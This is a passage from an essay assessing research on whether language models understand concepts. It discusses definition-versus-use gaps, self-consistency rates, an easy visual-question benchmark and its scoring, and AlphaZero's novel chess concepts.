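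Some of these failures occurred because rhyme depends on sound, which a model mostly has to infer from spelling. But models also failed in game theory, where sound plays no part. The argument's weaker step is its assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. Many students can recite a definition but can't use it, which is why educators distinguish understanding from memorisation. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter keystone that required judging examples correctly as well as giving the definition, but it predicted later success only slightly better. They didn't give the tasks to a comparison group of people, so nobody knows how often someone who gave a correct definition would have failed the tasks.

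They also checked whether models were consistent. In one test, a model wrote an example of a concept and later had to say whether that example fit the concept. In another, after answering a question correctly, the model wrote and answered a new question on the same topic, then graded its own answer.

| Model | Misjudged its own example | Misgraded its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
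| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |

The percentages are half the published scores, which are scaled so that random guessing scores 1. Of the nine models tested, the two that did worst on the first test were among the best three on the second, so the tests can't both be measuring one general lack of understanding. The second test also magnifies small error rates. Across all the models, the rate of self-contradiction was 31%, which is what we would expect from a model that made unrelated mistakes 19% of the time when answering and 19% when grading. In one published case, Claude correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong.

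The results show that when these models defined a concept correctly, the definition was poor evidence that they could use the concept. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

### Easy questions, asked many times

More recently, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested current models for the same kind of gap in *Humanity's First Exam*, using questions that people usually answer in about a minute. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions come in 136 families, each made up of an original and three close variants.

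The researchers, at Google, asked 18 models each question six times. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which means 16 correct answers out of 16. For one question with c right answers out of six, the chance that four tries picked at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

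where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. With six right answers this is 1, but with five it is 5/15, or a third. A single mistake in a family's 24 answers therefore leaves the single-try score at 96% and cuts the family's score to 33%. On this measure the top five models averaged 85.8%.

If a model had a 97% chance of being right on every try, whatever the question, it would get 16 in a row only about 61% of the time. The actual rate is higher, so the mistakes must cluster in particular families of questions, which looks more like a gap in ability than random error. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

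The evidence that people are more reliable is weaker than the benchmark's title suggests. Four people answered each original question once, and 90.8% of their answers were right, a lower rate than the best models achieved. All four were right on only 63% of the questions. No person answered the same question four times or attempted the variants. The selection of questions also favoured people, since Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least three of the four people had answered correctly and at least one earlier model had got wrong.

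The test is better evidence about what kinds of mistakes models make than about how often they make them. It also has limited bearing on language, because someone who miscounts mugs in a picture still knows what a mug is, and only three of the 136 families test whether a model grasps what a speaker implies.

Models can be more consistent than people on matters of opinion. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which examines whether models can stand in for human survey participants, reports that people give the same answer to a reworded values question about 85% of the time, while eight of nine models did so every time. The ninth, Scout, repeated its answers on a personality test more consistently than people do, but was also more likely than people to agree with opposing descriptions of itself. People who contradict themselves usually also change their answers when asked again, so Scout's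 steady contradictions are closer to the non-human pattern that Hayles's thesis predicts.

*CogGym* (2026), a benchmark built from published experiments on human cognition, found another such pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made by rival companies, tended to differ from human judgements in the same experiments and match them in the rest. The models gave overconfident, tightly clustered answers where people's answers were graded and varied. These shared differences probably come from something common to how companies build or train such models.

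### Different, partial or absent

These failures are poor evidence that models understand nothing. A system with no grasp of a concept could only guess which examples of it were good and which were bad, and even the models of early 2025 did much better than guessing. Their understanding was probably partial. They had learned what people say about a rhyme scheme or a game more thoroughly than how to produce one, much as a student may know a rule before they can apply it.

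Models acquire these things in an unusual order, however. People can count mugs years before they can explain game theory, whereas models learned to explain it while they still miscounted mugs. This supports a modest version of Hayles's thesis, that models have a partial understanding with gaps where a person would have none. It doesn't yet support the stronger version, that models grasp something in a way people can't, because a learner may make odd mistakes just by learning the same things in a different order.

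The stronger version of this claim requires a model to succeed in a way unfamiliar to people, and research on chess shows how to look for such a success. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself, for concepts that guided its moves but didn't appear in human games. After four grandmasters studied positions illustrating these concepts, they got better at solving other positions of the same kind. The concepts were therefore useful and new to experts, so people couldn't have projected them onto the program, and the program couldn't have copied them from human players.

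A language model could pass a similar test by finding a regularity in how people speak or behave that nobody had noticed, and stating it clearly enough for researchers to confirm it with new evidence. Researchers would find it harder to rule out that the model had borrowed the idea, since it has read so much of what people have already noticed. ChatGPT's reading of Henry James falls far short of this test, because a good student might have given even its best answers.
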